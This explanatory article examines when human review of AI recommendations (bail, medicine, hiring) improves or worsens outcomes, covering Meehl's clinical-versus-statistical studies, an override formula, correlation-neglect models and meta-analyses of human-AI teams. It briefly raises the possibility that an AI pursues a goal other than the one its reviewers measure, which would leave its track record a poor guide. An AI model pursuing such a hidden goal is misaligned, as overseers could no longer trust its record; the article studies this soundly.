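# Human Review of AI Decisions, and When Overriding the AI Makes Outcomes Worse

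## What human oversight of AI decisions is, and the argument against it

Human oversight of AI decisions means that a person reviews what an AI system recommends or does and has the power to change it. In bail decisions, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant who has been arrested waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a program uses the charge, the defendant's age and any earlier failures to appear to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss the next court date, and then recommends release. The judge reads the recommendation but can still order jail. Doing so would be an override, meaning a reviewer's decision to do something other than what the AI recommended.

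Many laws and companies require this kind of arrangement, on the natural assumption that a second check can only help. The argument against it is that once the AI is good enough, the judge's overrides do more harm than good, even by the standard she would choose herself, and the hours she spends on review are wasted.

### Forms of oversight

The program in the example is advisory AI, which means that it recommends and a person still makes the formal decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people conflate in ordinary speech. An advisory system stops at the recommendation. Other arrangements let the machine go further, and their usual names describe where the person stands relative to the "loop" of decisions.

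With a human in the loop, a person must approve or change each AI decision before it takes effect. A judge, for example, must sign each order before the defendant is released or jailed. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can step in. The program would issue release orders by itself, and a magistrate would follow them on a screen and stop any that looked wrong. With a human over the loop, people set rules for the program and audit its results, but don't review individual cases as they arise. They decide beforehand which charges the program may handle and how many missed court dates they will tolerate. Afterwards they audit thousands of cases together and change the rules if the results are bad.

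The boundaries between these roles are unclear in practice. A magistrate who has four seconds for each order is on the loop in name only. Advisory AI can also be a looser arrangement than having a human in the loop, since a doctor may be free never to open the diagnostic program on her computer. The argument against oversight concerns people in or on the loop, who can change individual decisions. It mostly doesn't apply to people over the loop, and some of its supporters want to give them a larger role.

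### The two errors a reviewer can make

A reviewer can override a recommendation that was right, or accept one that was wrong. A recommendation is right if it serves the outcome that the reviewer herself accepts as the purpose of the decision. Suppose the judge wants defendants to return to court and does not want to jail anyone who would have returned. She makes the first error if the program advises release and she jails a defendant who would have appeared, and the second if she follows its advice to release a defendant who then disappears.

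Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The error-catching rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that she correctly overrides. The false-override rate is the share of its right recommendations that she overrides. Both rates are needed, because a judge who always follows the AI makes no false overrides but catches no errors, and one who always reverses it catches every error but also overrides every right recommendation. A judge who reverses 20 percent of the wrong recommendations and 20 percent of the right ones does no better than if she chose which ones to reverse at random. Review is useful only if the error-catching rate is higher than the false-override rate, and how much higher it has to be depends on how often the AI is right.

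People do miss glaring errors. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column carried by *The Straits Times*, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite error, overriding a machine that is right, is harder to see, because a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether the defendant would have come to court. Some overrides are not errors, because the judge may care about something the program doesn't take into account, such as a frightened witness. Studies of real bail decisions have to separate these overrides from mistakes.

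### Meehl and the broken leg

The dispute began well before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from a file of facts. In clinical prediction, a trained person reads the file, perhaps interviews the subject, and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table. Meehl collected the studies in which researchers had checked both kinds of forecast against actual outcomes.

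One of them concerned parole, a decision close to bail. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) recounts how the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 Illinois parolees in 1928 and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offenses, favored or weighed against each one's success on parole. Prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reproduces extracts from Meehl's book, gives the scores of two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent. The comparison probably makes the psychiatrists look better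 than they were, because they could set aside doubtful cases that the count had to include.

Experts can have more information than a statistical equation and still predict no better. In a study of 162 Minnesota freshmen, counselors and a two-variable equation both forecast first-quarter grades. The counselors had the equation's two variables, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their forecasts correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the equation. Meehl first judged the difference statistically insignificant, but forty years later he and Grove counted the gap for men as significant.

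Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one of them the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the studies involved predicting one of only three outcomes (success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis), and he thought it was too early to make a sweeping generalization.

He also saw that people should sometimes override a formula. In his example, an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to figure in the data behind it, so any sensible person would disregard its forecast. The broken leg has since become the standard example of private information, which means relevant facts available to the reviewer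 but not to the AI.

The broken-leg example is easy to apply too widely. A broken leg is a plain fact that anyone can check, it almost settles the question by itself, and it seldom happens. The counselors' interview notes were also private information, but they didn't settle the question. The example therefore rules out a policy of never overriding, but it doesn't show whether people who are free to override will do so only in cases like it.

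In another study in Meehl's book, by Melton, fourteen counselors forecast the grades of 543 entering students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Even when counselors knew the formula's forecast, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate, though the difference was only on the border of significance. Their adjustments therefore seem to have made the predictions worse. However, counselors who predicted badly by themselves did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's forecasts.

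By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 studies to compare. Of these, 64 clearly favored the formula, 64 came out roughly even and 8 favored the clinician. They counted a difference as clear if it was about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies that favored the clinician had no profession or subject in common. In the full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 percent.

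These studies mainly compared a person's judgment with a formula's, rather than letting the person see the formula's answer and correct it. They are strong evidence that the formula is usually at least as good as the person, but weaker evidence about overrides, which Melton's borderline result addresses more directly.

Clinicians often replied that they used both equations and their own judgment, so there was no dispute. Grove and Meehl answered that using both doesn't help when the two disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit or reject him, and a rule about overrides determines which prediction it follows.

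### The argument in five premises

The modern argument puts a much more capable AI where Meehl had a formula. It runs as follows.

1. The AI is better than the reviewer on average, by the reviewer's own measure.
2. Reviewers cannot tell well enough which of the AI's recommendations are wrong.
3. Review has costs: wages, delay, and whatever else the reviewer could have achieved with the time, which is the opportunity cost of review.
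4. The AI is in fact aimed at the reviewer's measure, and not at some other goal that merely went along with it in testing.
5. As AI capabilities grow, premises 1 to 3 hold for more and more decisions.

The conclusion is that above some level of AI accuracy, called the crossover point, a given reviewer's overrides lower the average result. Review that never leads to an override takes time and money without changing the result.

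The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its decisions if she can tell when it is wrong. For example, a nurse who can't read a heart scan may notice that the scan belongs to another patient. Premise 1 matters because it means the reviewer has fewer errors to catch. If a program is wrong in one case out of 50, its reviewer has only one decision to correct and could wrongly override any of the other 49.

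The costs in premise 3 count against review even when the reviewer's good and bad overrides cancel out, though they do not make any override mistaken. In an early version of this complaint, Meehl worked out the staff hours behind a case conference at the Veterans Administration, the American health service for former soldiers. He conservatively estimated that reaching a decision that way cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision.

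Premise 4 was hardly an issue for Meehl, because people could see what a two-variable equation was predicting just by reading it, which isn't possible with a large AI system. If the system has learned to pursue a goal other than the one the reviewer measures, a good record on past cases may be a poor guide to cases where the two goals call for different decisions, so even a mediocre reviewer might be worth having.

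Premise 5 is a forecast, and a person could accept the other four for one kind of decision today without believing it.

### Who asserts it and who rejects it

Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist, makes the strong version of the argument against human oversight. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Nielsen (2025) writes that the human-in-the-loop paradigm "must die or be drastically reduced". He illustrates the cost argument by comparing an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, instantly and almost for free, with a human–AI team that is right 96 percent of the time after half an hour of expensive labor. He thinks an organization will rightly choose the AI. The numbers are invented, and whether one more correct decision in a hundred is worth half an hour of labor on every case surely depends on the kind of case, though it might well be worth it for bail.

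Nielsen still sees a role for people. He distinguishes agency (deciding what task to start) from judgment about how to do it, and he thinks only judgment is losing its value fast. He grants that people still add something in creative work and wherever the AI makes errors they can catch. He also expects designers to spend more of their effort on the rules under which AI agents operate, which amounts to putting people over the loop.

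Jason Collins, who writes about behavioral science, reached a similar conclusion for a narrower class of decisions. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he argues for removing recruiters from simple prediction tasks, such as guessing applicants' math ability from their résumés.

In *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, putting physicians in or on the loop to correct it will probably worsen its performance. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Chess is a possible model. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of human and computer. But chess has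 fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and the four concede that most of their medical evidence comes from simulated exams. Two of them also have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture in which Vinod Khosla has invested, and Vinod Khosla also has a stake in OpenAI.

The American Medical Association takes the opposite position and prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist physicians' judgment and not replace it. The American College of Physicians likewise holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision making. In the statements Medical Economics quotes, both groups describe the proper role of a physician and do not dispute the accuracy figures. Part of the disagreement is therefore over whether average accuracy alone should determine that role.

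Some employers also favor review. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The *Financial Times* column that mentions this is skeptical of giving humans the final say, but for different reasons than Nielsen's. It warns that machines work too fast for anyone to follow, that people trust them too readily, and that whoever signs off may be blamed for a failure she had no real chance to prevent. The reviewers it describes override too little, while the counselors in Melton's study seem to have overridden too much. Both groups fail to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. As a remedy, the column offers the example of airline pilots, who train on the ways automation fails and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills, whereas Nielsen would in many cases take the person out of the decision.

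## How to calculate whether overriding an AI helps

In a yes-or-no decision such as release or jail, overriding the AI reverses the outcome, so an override either corrects an error or introduces one. The effect of review on accuracy is therefore the number of errors the reviewer corrects minus the number she introduces, which can be calculated from three rates.

### The override formula

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its recommendations that are right. The reviewer has an error-catching rate *r* and a false-override rate *f*. The AI is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases and she corrects r of those, which adds r(1 − a) to accuracy. It is right in a share a of cases and she reverses f of those, which takes away fa. So review changes accuracy by

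r(1 − a) − fa

The two terms are equal when a = r / (r + f), which is the crossover point.

Suppose the judge catches half of the bail program's errors and wrongly overrides one in 20 of its right recommendations, so that r = 0.5 and f = 0.05. Her crossover point is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. Over 1,000 cases, her overrides have these effects:

| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations she catches | Right recommendations she overrides | Change in accuracy |
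|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | +6 points |
| 0.90 | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | +0.5 points |
| 0.95 | 25 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | −2.25 points |

The judge is just as good at spotting errors in the last row as in the first, but the program makes fewer of them.

The formula does not include the judge's accuracy when she decides alone. A judge who would be right only 60 percent of the time without the program could still improve on a program that is right 90 percent of the time, as long as she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In general, r / f must be larger than the odds that a recommendation is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 at 80 percent accuracy, 19 to 1 at 95 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent. If the program is right 99 percent of the time, a judge who catches half its errors must reverse fewer than about one in 200 right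 recommendations to improve on it.

Calculations of this kind are older than today's AI. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harms of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and how often failures occur. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory, which also uses misses and false alarms, to people checking an AI's outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness.

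### Rates from experiments

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases, the AI was right and the person's first judgment was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of these cases. In another 13 percent of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first judgment was right. People kept their own answer in 80 percent of those. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls measures of this kind relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance.

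Those percentages cover only the disagreements, so they are not f and r themselves. If people who agree with the AI at first stay with it, as Berger and colleagues assume, the averages imply that r was about 0.45 and f about 0.18. The crossover point would then be about 0.71. The AI was right more often than that, so people's overrides lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points compared with the AI alone. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and results varied a lot across the datasets. In some of them, people with AI advice did better than the AI.

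The same data show that catching more errors doesn't always improve outcomes. Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. The tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers 47 percent of the time, far less often than people who had seen the AI's advice, but sided with the AI's right answers 71 percent of the time. In the formula, r fell to about 0.27 and f to about 0.08, which puts the crossover point at about 0.77, about equal to the AI's accuracy. The arrangement beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, though it needed a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

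Another experiment was close to the crossover point. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right 66.7 percent of the time. Participants followed 81.6 percent of its right recommendations and were right 66.1 percent of the time overall, which implies an f of about 0.18 and an r of about 0.35. When the AI supported its recommendations with predicted outcomes, participants followed more of the right ones (83.8 percent) but overrode fewer of the wrong ones (29.1 percent), and the two effects almost canceled out. The predicted outcomes seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was right.

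With more than two options, a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation also has to find the right answer. The formula still works if r counts only the wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right answer, but r is then likely to be lower. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 low-confidence questions, some of them with what the study calls top-2 assistance from a model. The assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

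### When some errors are worse than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To relax that, let G be the gain from catching an error, L the loss from a false override and c the cost of reviewing one case. The value of review per case is then

r(1 − a)G − faL − c

Suppose a program reads scans for cancer, and 99 percent of the scans it clears are in fact clear. A radiologist with r = 0.5 and f = 0.05 reviews the cleared scans. She catches a missed tumor in 0.5 percent of them and orders a needless biopsy in 4.95 percent. If the two outcomes mattered equally, her review would do far more harm than good. But if catching a tumor does 20 times as much good as a needless biopsy does harm, and L is the harm of a needless biopsy, her review gains 0.10L and loses 0.0495L per scan. That is a net benefit of about 0.05L before the cost of her time. The break-even ratio is 9.9. Review is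 worthwhile if c, the cost of her time per scan, is less than about 0.05L.

High stakes don't justify every override, though. When the same program recommends a biopsy, overriding it means sending the patient home. A correct override then spares the patient a needless biopsy, while a false one misses a tumor, so the benefit of catching an error is only a twentieth of the harm from a false override. An organization should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of recommendation, with separate values of a, r and f. It may well find that only one kind deserves review.

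Review also takes more time in some cases than in others. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that advice can improve an expert's judgment only when it contradicts that judgment, and that experts spend a lot of time reconciling the two.

### Why the two rates change as the AI improves

The formula's main weakness is that it holds r and f fixed while a rises. A better AI may make fewer blatant errors, leaving ones that are harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely see an error may look less carefully. Both would lower r. Reviewers who learn that the AI is good may also override it less often, which would lower both r and f.

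How people use an AI's advice also depends on what they know about its accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a lie-detection experiment with AI advisers of different quality. Participants advised by the weaker AIs tended to become less accurate than they had been on their own if they weren't told how accurate the AI was. Those who were told relied on the advice less and didn't lose accuracy. An organization that measures r and f with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time therefore can't assume that the same rates will apply to one that is right 95 percent of the time.

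A reviewer can also change the rates herself by requiring more evidence before she overrides. In the standard version of signal detection theory, her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones is fixed, but she chooses how much evidence to require. If the judge with r = 0.5 and f = 0.05 becomes more reluctant to override and catches only a quarter of the program's errors, the theory implies that her false-override rate falls to about 0.01 and her crossover point rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. With a program that is 95 percent accurate, her overrides would then add about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, a net gain of about three correct decisions in every 1,000, instead of taking away 2.25 points.

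Berger and colleagues found a case where people needed to be more reluctant to override the AI. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time, while people working alone were right 51 percent of the time. Taking more of the AI's advice would have made people considerably more accurate, even if they had become no better at judging which advice to take.

### Why a perfectly rational reviewer could never be harmed

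A perfectly rational reviewer would know how reliable the AI is, how reliable she is, and how often they make the same mistakes. She could then overrule the AI only when the evidence pointed against its decision. Because she could always copy the AI or ignore it, she would do at least as well, on average, as either the AI alone or herself without it.

Suppose the judge overrides the program whenever she notices a warning sign, such as a defendant who gives conflicting addresses. The sign appears in half of the cases where the program is wrong and in 5 percent of the cases where it is right. If the program is 80 percent accurate, the sign appears in 140 of 1,000 cases, and the program is wrong in 100 of those, so a rational judge overrides it. If the program is 95 percent accurate, the sign appears in about 72 cases, and the program is wrong in only 25 of those, so a rational judge follows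 it despite the sign. The 2.25-point loss in the original example happens only because the judge keeps using a rule that made sense with a weaker program.

Extra information can lower the average result only if people misuse it, leaving aside the time and money spent obtaining it. Predicting when a person and an AI will do worse together therefore requires some account of how people misuse information.

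### A model of misuse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one kind of misuse mathematically. It compares a person's decisions with and without an AI's recommendation. Her improvement equals the value of the AI's information minus a behavioral penalty. The value is what a perfectly rational person with her knowledge could gain from that information, and the penalty is how far her actual decisions fall short of the rational ones. If the penalty is larger than the value, she would have done better without the AI.

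How much value an AI adds depends on both its accuracy and whether it draws on evidence the human hasn't already used. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 percent of those who don't. A flag from only one of them raises the chance of disease to 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, and they drew on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent, which could lead to treatment. If the AI had only summarized an X-ray that the doctor had already read, its flag would have added very little.

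Those two cases differ in information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Overlap is near 0 if the AI uses thousands of old records while the doctor examines the patient, and near 1 if both rely on the same scan. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field and stays about the same as AI improves, because an AI that takes in more evidence from the same pool picks up facts the person has and facts the person lacks in roughly constant proportions. Overlap would change if the AI got a new kind of evidence, such as data from a new sensor.

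The misuse in the model is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent and so counting it twice. A doctor who sees the AI agree with her may become much more confident, although the AI has only reread her X-ray. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this in the laboratory. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer signals and earned more for accurate estimates. In one round the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the first signal, 12, and then the average of 12 with each of the others, which gave 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew exactly how the computers had produced the numbers and could have worked backward to the originals. Someone who simply averaged the four messages would get 9.88,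 because the first signal counts too many times. (The true number in that round was 10, so the mistake happened to help.)

On average, participants in the second group partly double-counted the first signal, though most individuals either solved the problem correctly or double-counted the signal almost fully. The online appendix to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* lists a median score of 0.68 for this group, where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is full neglect. The median was almost the same, 0.65, when payments were higher.

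### Thresholds for low, intermediate and high overlap

In the part of the model that produces exact thresholds, the person estimates a quantity, and the loss is her average squared error. The quality of evidence is its precision, so evidence with twice the precision has half the variance. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's evidence, m that of the AI's evidence, and T the sum of the three. With λ for the overlap, the average squared errors are:

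- person alone: 1 / (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (p + m)
- person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1 / T + 2λm / T²

With no overlap, the last term disappears and neglect does no harm. As overlap grows, the outcome follows one of three patterns.

If overlap is below one half, the person always does better with the AI than without it, even if the AI is weak, because most of what it contributes is new to her. She also does better than the AI alone until its evidence becomes precise enough. If p and h are equal and overlap is 0.45, the AI alone starts to do better when its evidence is about 1.55 times as precise as hers.

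At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the reviewer's decisions worse, because it mostly repeats what she already knows and she mistakes that for confirmation. If overlap is 0.67, the best decisions come from the reviewer alone when the AI's precision is below 0.68 times hers, from the reviewer with the AI's help when it is between 0.68 and about 1.10 times hers, and from the AI alone above that.

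If overlap is high (above 0.75 when p and h are equal), the person and the AI do not do best together at any level of AI. Whichever has the more precise evidence should decide alone.

### Whether the AI alone must eventually win

In all of these patterns, the AI alone eventually does best. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it stays the same. The conclusion depends entirely on the second condition, which they state openly. In the same model, a perfectly rational person working with the AI never does worse than the AI alone, however good the AI gets.

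The evidence available to the AI also limits how far it can improve. Suppose overlap is 0.45 and all the records open to the AI would bring it to at most 1.3 times a doctor's precision, because she can also see how the patient looks and moves and it can't. The AI would never reach the threshold of 1.55, so her involvement would keep improving the result despite her double counting. New sensors might remove that limit, so it may not always be a reason to keep her involved.

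It's also unclear how common this particular mistake is in practice. The person in the model knows exactly how precise she and the AI are, and her only error is to overlook the overlap. People in the datasets Berger and colleagues pooled mostly made a different mistake, sticking to their own answer when the AI was right. That is also misuse and would also favor automation, but probably with different thresholds. As evidence that people combine the two sources badly, Amin and colleagues cite research in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

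Whether people learn to use AI better seems to depend largely on whether they get feedback on their decisions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was in each answer, guessed whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether their guess was correct. Over repeated trials, they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received AI recommendations but no explicit feedback, and showed no overall sign of learning. When feedback is limited, people use rules of thumb that lead them to rely on the AI sometimes too much and sometimes too little, according to research by Lu and Yin cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026).

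*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decisions, of which only six told participants how their decisions had turned out. Without that feedback, participants had no chance to learn, so the poor results in many of these studies may partly reflect how researchers designed them. But many real reviewers don't get this feedback either. A judge, for example, never learns whether a defendant she jailed would have come to court.

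To avoid correlation neglect, a doctor also needs to know how much of the AI's evidence they already have, which they can't learn from how often the AI is right. The mistake may be easier to fix than it sounds. It almost disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann reduced the number of messages to two. It also became rare when the same participants saw both the original signals and the averaged ones, which drew their attention to the repetition. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic once they noticed the problem. A display that separated the AI's new evidence from what the doctor had already seen might have a similar effect, although a patient's file is far more complicated than the four numbers in the experiment.

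With overlap at 0.45, the AI alone is as accurate as a double-counting person working with it when its precision is 1.55 times hers. At that point, a perfectly rational person working with the AI would have an average squared error about 5 percent smaller than the AI's. Better training or displays could achieve at most that reduction, which would have to be worth more than the cost of her time.

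## How people working with AI compare with AI alone

A reviewer who misuses an AI's advice can be less accurate than the AI but still more accurate than she would have been without it. If a hospital finds that its doctors diagnose more accurately with a certain program, the program might still be more accurate alone. Researchers distinguish augmentation, in which the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, from complementarity, in which they do better than either alone. Many papers call the second "synergy". The argument against human review depends on how often complementarity does not occur.

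### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of such comparisons. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, chosen from an initial 5,126. Among other criteria, each paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many experiments had several conditions, so they yielded 370 comparisons.

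Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale. The scale, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

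The AI usually helped people. On the outcomes the experiments measured, a person working with an AI did better on average than the person alone, with a g of +0.64 (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74). But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The first of those baselines is demanding because an analyst picks the better performer after seeing the results, and luck will sometimes have helped whichever came out ahead. This probably makes the combinations look a little worse than they were. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the combinations beat that baseline in one large group of experiments.

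In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, with a g of +0.46 (interval 0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54 (interval −0.71 to −0.37), although people still did much better with the AI's help than without it.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, such as a judge deciding between release and jail, the average g was −0.27. When they created something, such as text or an image, it was +0.19, although this estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference overall.

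### Two tasks with equally accurate AI

One of the studies in the collection used the same procedure, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in another they had to classify pictures of birds. (The review task is separate from the one mentioned earlier in which the AI was right 87 percent of the time.)

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
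|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases in both tasks. People working with it reached 90 percent accuracy on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, and more if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they corrected. An AI accuracy of 73 percent was therefore below the crossover point for the bird task and above it for the review task.

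Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better alone is "probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI". If that is right, the first two premises of the argument against review tend to be true together, since reviewers who are less accurate than the AI also tend to be poor at spotting its errors. This remains a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from comparing different tasks and experiments rather than from randomly varying participants' skill.

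### Objections to the meta-analysis

The main objection is that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the same 74 papers and finds that the typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with feedback. With feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

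Feedback made a bigger difference when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, the average g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. A plausible reason is that a judge may see from an explanation that the bail program relied heavily on a defendant's old address, but she could learn only from feedback that the program tends to be wrong when it does so.

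However, the favorable figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The re-analysis calls for experiments that would settle the question. For now, it gives good reason to doubt that people working with an AI stronger than they are must do worse than the AI alone, but it is weak evidence that training reviewers would make these combinations do better.

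Participants may also have had nothing to add to the AI's answer. The same re-analysis cites an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments don't give people enough information to find the right answer, however rational they are. Someone reading a hotel review on a screen sees only the words the AI sees, whereas a judge can also watch the defendant and question a witness. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate reviewers who have information the AI lacks, though Meehl's counselors had such information and still didn't beat the equation.

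In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion. Malone thinks organizations should redesign how people and AI work together rather than give up on collaboration.

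The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The collection ends three months after GPT-4's release, so it offers little evidence about people working with modern language models. As models become more capable, AI should be stronger than people at more tasks, and combinations have done worse on such tasks. But people can question a language model about a case, which they couldn't do with most earlier classifiers, and that might help them use it better.

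### Better models with the same joint quality

In an experiment with newer models, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people's work improves as the AI does. The study recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Screening removed about 90 percent of applicants. Each participant worked either without AI or with a chatbot that ran one of 13 language models.

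The tasks resembled ordinary professional work, such as evaluating supplier contracts or analyzing a statistical test, and took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if it scored at least 5 out of 7. The graders had more than five years of experience in the relevant field.

For tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also had the graders score 109 answers that models had produced alone. People without AI averaged 3.52 points, and people using one of the models averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6.0. But the grades of people working with AI stayed at about 4.35, no matter how powerful their model was.

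Weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 points alone, and people who used them scored higher than that. But people who used the strongest models scored lower than the roughly 5 to 6 points those models got alone. If the averages are right, human involvement stopped improving quality once a model scored about 4.35 points alone.

The flat line is an uncertain estimate based on 167 answers by people with AI. Within the margin of error, their grades could have risen by as much as a quarter of a point, or fallen by as much as a third of a point, for each tenfold increase in computing power. Even a rise of a quarter of a point would be only half the increase in the models' own grades, so people probably failed to pass on much of the improvement. In a separate calculation, grades rose with the model's release date, but that calculation counts people without AI as if they had a model from November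 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI at all.

Merali concludes that people actively made the best models' output worse. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because participants wrote their own requests to a chatbot and decided how much to use it, rather than editing the model answers that were graded. They rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 on average on a five-point scale. Some participants may have made an excellent answer worse, but others may never have obtained one.

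If people spoil good AI answers, an employer might stop them from making changes. If they don't know how to get good answers from the AI, the employer could give them a finished draft to start from, which might improve their work while still letting them change the draft.

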